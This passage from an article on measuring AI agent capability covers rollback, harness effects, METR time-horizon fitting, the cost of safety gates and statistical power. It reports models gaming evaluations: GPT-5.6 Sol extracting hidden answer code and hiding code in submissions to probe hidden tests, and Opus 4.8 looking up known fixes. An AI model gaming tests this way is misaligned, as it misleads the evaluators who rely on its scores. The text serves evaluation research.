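Rollback can raise a score just by giving the agent more attempts. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, and a checker can recognise a correct result, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

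1 − (1 − p)^k

An agent that succeeds 40% of the time would reach about 78% with three attempts, without getting better at the task. AgentRewind allowed unlimited returns to checkpoints, so its higher success rate reflects both well-chosen checkpoints and extra attempts.

MettleBench's feedback on rejected submissions can also help the agent. In the task with the leaked credentials, the first message reports that a scanning tool gives wrong figures and suggests reconsidering which objects the tool examines and how it recognises a match. Reporting success on the first submission separately would show how much the agent can do without such hints.

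### When a control makes a score more accurate

A control that closes off shortcuts can lower a score and still improve its construct validity, which is the degree to which the score measures what it is said to measure.

SWE-bench Pro uses bugs that real projects have already fixed, so an agent with internet access may be able to look up the fix. Jain tested this for Cursor in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* by removing the projects' Git history and blocking all network access except to package registries. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

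The restrictions also changed a ranking. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark, Composer 2.5 scored about 3 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6 in the ordinary harness and more than 4 points lower in the restricted one. This result is more credible because Cursor had little commercial reason to publish it. Some of the drop may come from losing legitimate uses of the internet, such as reading documentation. Jain acknowledges that broad access may be part of the task when a benchmark is meant to test how well an agent uses a project's surroundings.

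Closing shortcuts doesn't fix faulty tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken and warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent the case for a model's safety.

### Harness effects without a safety control

Parts of the harness unrelated to safety can also cause large differences in score. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like puzzles that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* a best score for Astra of 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

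The gap isn't due to a safety control. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts the conversation when it gets long. The two best scores also come from different reasoning settings. With both harnesses at the maximum setting, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%.

ARC Prize treats the two scores as measures of different things. The standard harness compares models from different companies under the same conditions, while the other shows what Astra can do with features that OpenAI designed for it. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other can mislead. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the standard harness.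 OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that the same two features, retained reasoning and compaction, greatly improved Sol's results.

Pausing and restoring a run can change what information the model retains. If a harness resumes from the visible transcript without the hidden reasoning, the agent might do worse even though every file is intact. The ARC-AGI-3 results don't measure the effect of that loss, but they suggest that an evaluator should check for it before attributing a lower score to the pause itself. The higher-scoring harness also carries forward reasoning that ARC Prize can't read, so a setup that helps the agent may let an outside monitor see less of its reasoning.

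### How a time horizon is fitted

A time horizon summarises results on tasks of different lengths. METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a full day, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains, and records how consistently the model completes each one. It then fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% to near 0% as tasks get longer. One way to write the curve is:

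p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% time horizon (the value of t at which that chance is one half), and b controls how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer. The fitting procedure finds the values of h and b that best match the model's successes and failures.

The result depends heavily on the longest tasks, where a decision about cheating can also matter most. In the following invented example, a model never cheats on one-hour tasks but cheats in 17% of its runs on four-hour tasks and 30% on 16-hour tasks.

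| Treatment of cheating runs | Success, 1-hour tasks | Success, 4-hour tasks | Success, 16-hour tasks | Fitted horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 80% | 50% | 20% | 4 hours |
| Discard | 80% | 60% | 29% | About 6 hours |
| Count as successes | 80% | 67% | 50% | 16 hours |

#### METR's three values for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June, METR (2026) found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In other tasks, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

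| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of the three values robust. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several informative long tasks, and the highest value is far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably. METR concluded from other benchmark results and the general trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

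The 11.3-hour figure is the most useful of the three for a developer who wants work done within the rules. It may still understate what Sol can do, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Jain's figures suggest this can happen often. An auditing model judged that Opus 4.8 had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successful SWE-bench Pro runs. Counting all of those as failures would have given a score of about 32%, but Opus scored 73.0% when the restricted harness made looking up the answer much harder. The best remedy is therefore to close the loophole and rerun the tasks.

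METR's values also depend on how well it detects cheating, since undetected cases count as successes. METR adds that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats. Jain similarly saw more attempts when the instructions told the agent to keep working without stopping, which is close to what a developer asks of an overnight run.

#### What a gate does to the horizon

eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that a horizon of 11.3 hours doesn't mean an agent can run that long without a person. But controls can still affect the horizon, because longer tasks usually need more tool calls, which gives a gate more chances to make a mistake.

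In this example, the invented model with the four-hour horizon makes 30 calls for each hour of human work, and a gate wrongly blocks 0.4% of acceptable calls. If the first false block ended the run, success would fall from 80% to 71% on one-hour tasks, from 50% to 31% on four-hour tasks and from 20% to 3% on 16-hour tasks. The horizon, which is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, would drop from four hours to just over two. If the agent could retry after each block, the horizon would hardly change.

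### A fair test of what controls cost

An evaluator can measure how a control affects an agent's capability score by running the same tasks with and without it. Testing a gate and a rollback system requires four conditions, shown here with invented success rates.

| | Rollback off | Rollback on |
|---|---|---|
| Gate off | 62% | 70% |
| Gate on | 57% | 69% |

In this example, the gate lowers the score by 5 points without rollback but by only 1 point with it, perhaps because an agent that gets stuck after the gate blocks it can go back and try another approach. An evaluator who compared only runs with no controls and runs with both would find a gain of 7 points and might wrongly attribute part of it to the gate. Unlike OpenAI's replay of past incidents, this test would also include ordinary tasks in which nothing goes wrong.

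The comparison is fair only if the conditions match in every other respect:

- The model version, harness, instructions and sandbox resources should stay the same.
- Each run should have the same budget of tokens, working time and submissions, with the tokens that the gate uses reported separately. An agent without rollback should be free to spend what remains of its budget on repairs or a restart.
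- The agent should receive the same feedback in all four conditions, and none from hidden tests if the aim is to predict unattended work.
- The evaluator should run every task several times in each condition and mix the conditions over the day, because Anthropic has noticed, though not formally measured, that success rates vary with the time of day.
- The report should give separate counts of correct blocks, mistaken blocks, human interventions, restores, runs that the harness ended and harmful effects.

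If the evaluator restricts network access to make it safer to run the agent with the gate off, the same restriction has to apply in every condition. Otherwise, the comparison will also measure the effect of the restriction.

#### How small a cost the test can detect

Even a fair test can miss a cost if it has too few tasks. For n independent tasks with a success rate p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 82 tasks and 62% success, it is:

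√(0.62 × 0.38 / 82) ≈ 0.054

The score's standard error is about 5 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 51% to 73%. If the evaluator tested the gate on a separate set of 82 similar tasks, the standard error of the difference would be about 7.6 points, so a gate that reduced success by 3 points could easily appear harmless or even helpful.

Running the same tasks with and without the gate removes the differences in difficulty between two task sets. Suppose 10 of the 82 tasks succeed only without the gate and 6 succeed only with it. The estimated drop is then 4 tasks, or about 5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 5 points, which is still too uncertain to show that the gate lowers the success rate. If about a fifth of tasks changed outcome between conditions, the evaluator would need around 1,700 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of 3 points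 with one run per condition.

Repeated runs reduce the uncertainty that comes from the agent's variability. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified from three models in two harnesses. The score for a single attempt at each task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they used. They warn that reported improvements of 2 or 3 points may be noise.

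More runs can't make up for a narrow set of tasks, however. In the AgentRewind experiment, GPT-5.4's success without rollback or action review had a standard deviation of only 2.1 points between runs, partly because all three runs used the same 82 tasks. That figure applies to claims about those tasks, while the 5-point standard error is closer to the uncertainty about similar work in general. GPT-5.4's 28-point drop under action review is too large to dismiss as chance by either measure. The 2.5-point gain for GPT-5.4 mini is too small to show that the guard would help it on other tasks.

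When a control's effect is too small to show up in the success rate, the evaluator can measure the blocks directly. If the 82 tasks involve 50 acceptable calls each, a gate with a 0.4% false-positive rate would wrongly block about 16 of the 4,100 calls. If the errors are independent, the standard error of that rate would be about 0.1 percentage points. A person could then read what the agent did after each block and see whether it lost 30 seconds or abandoned the task.
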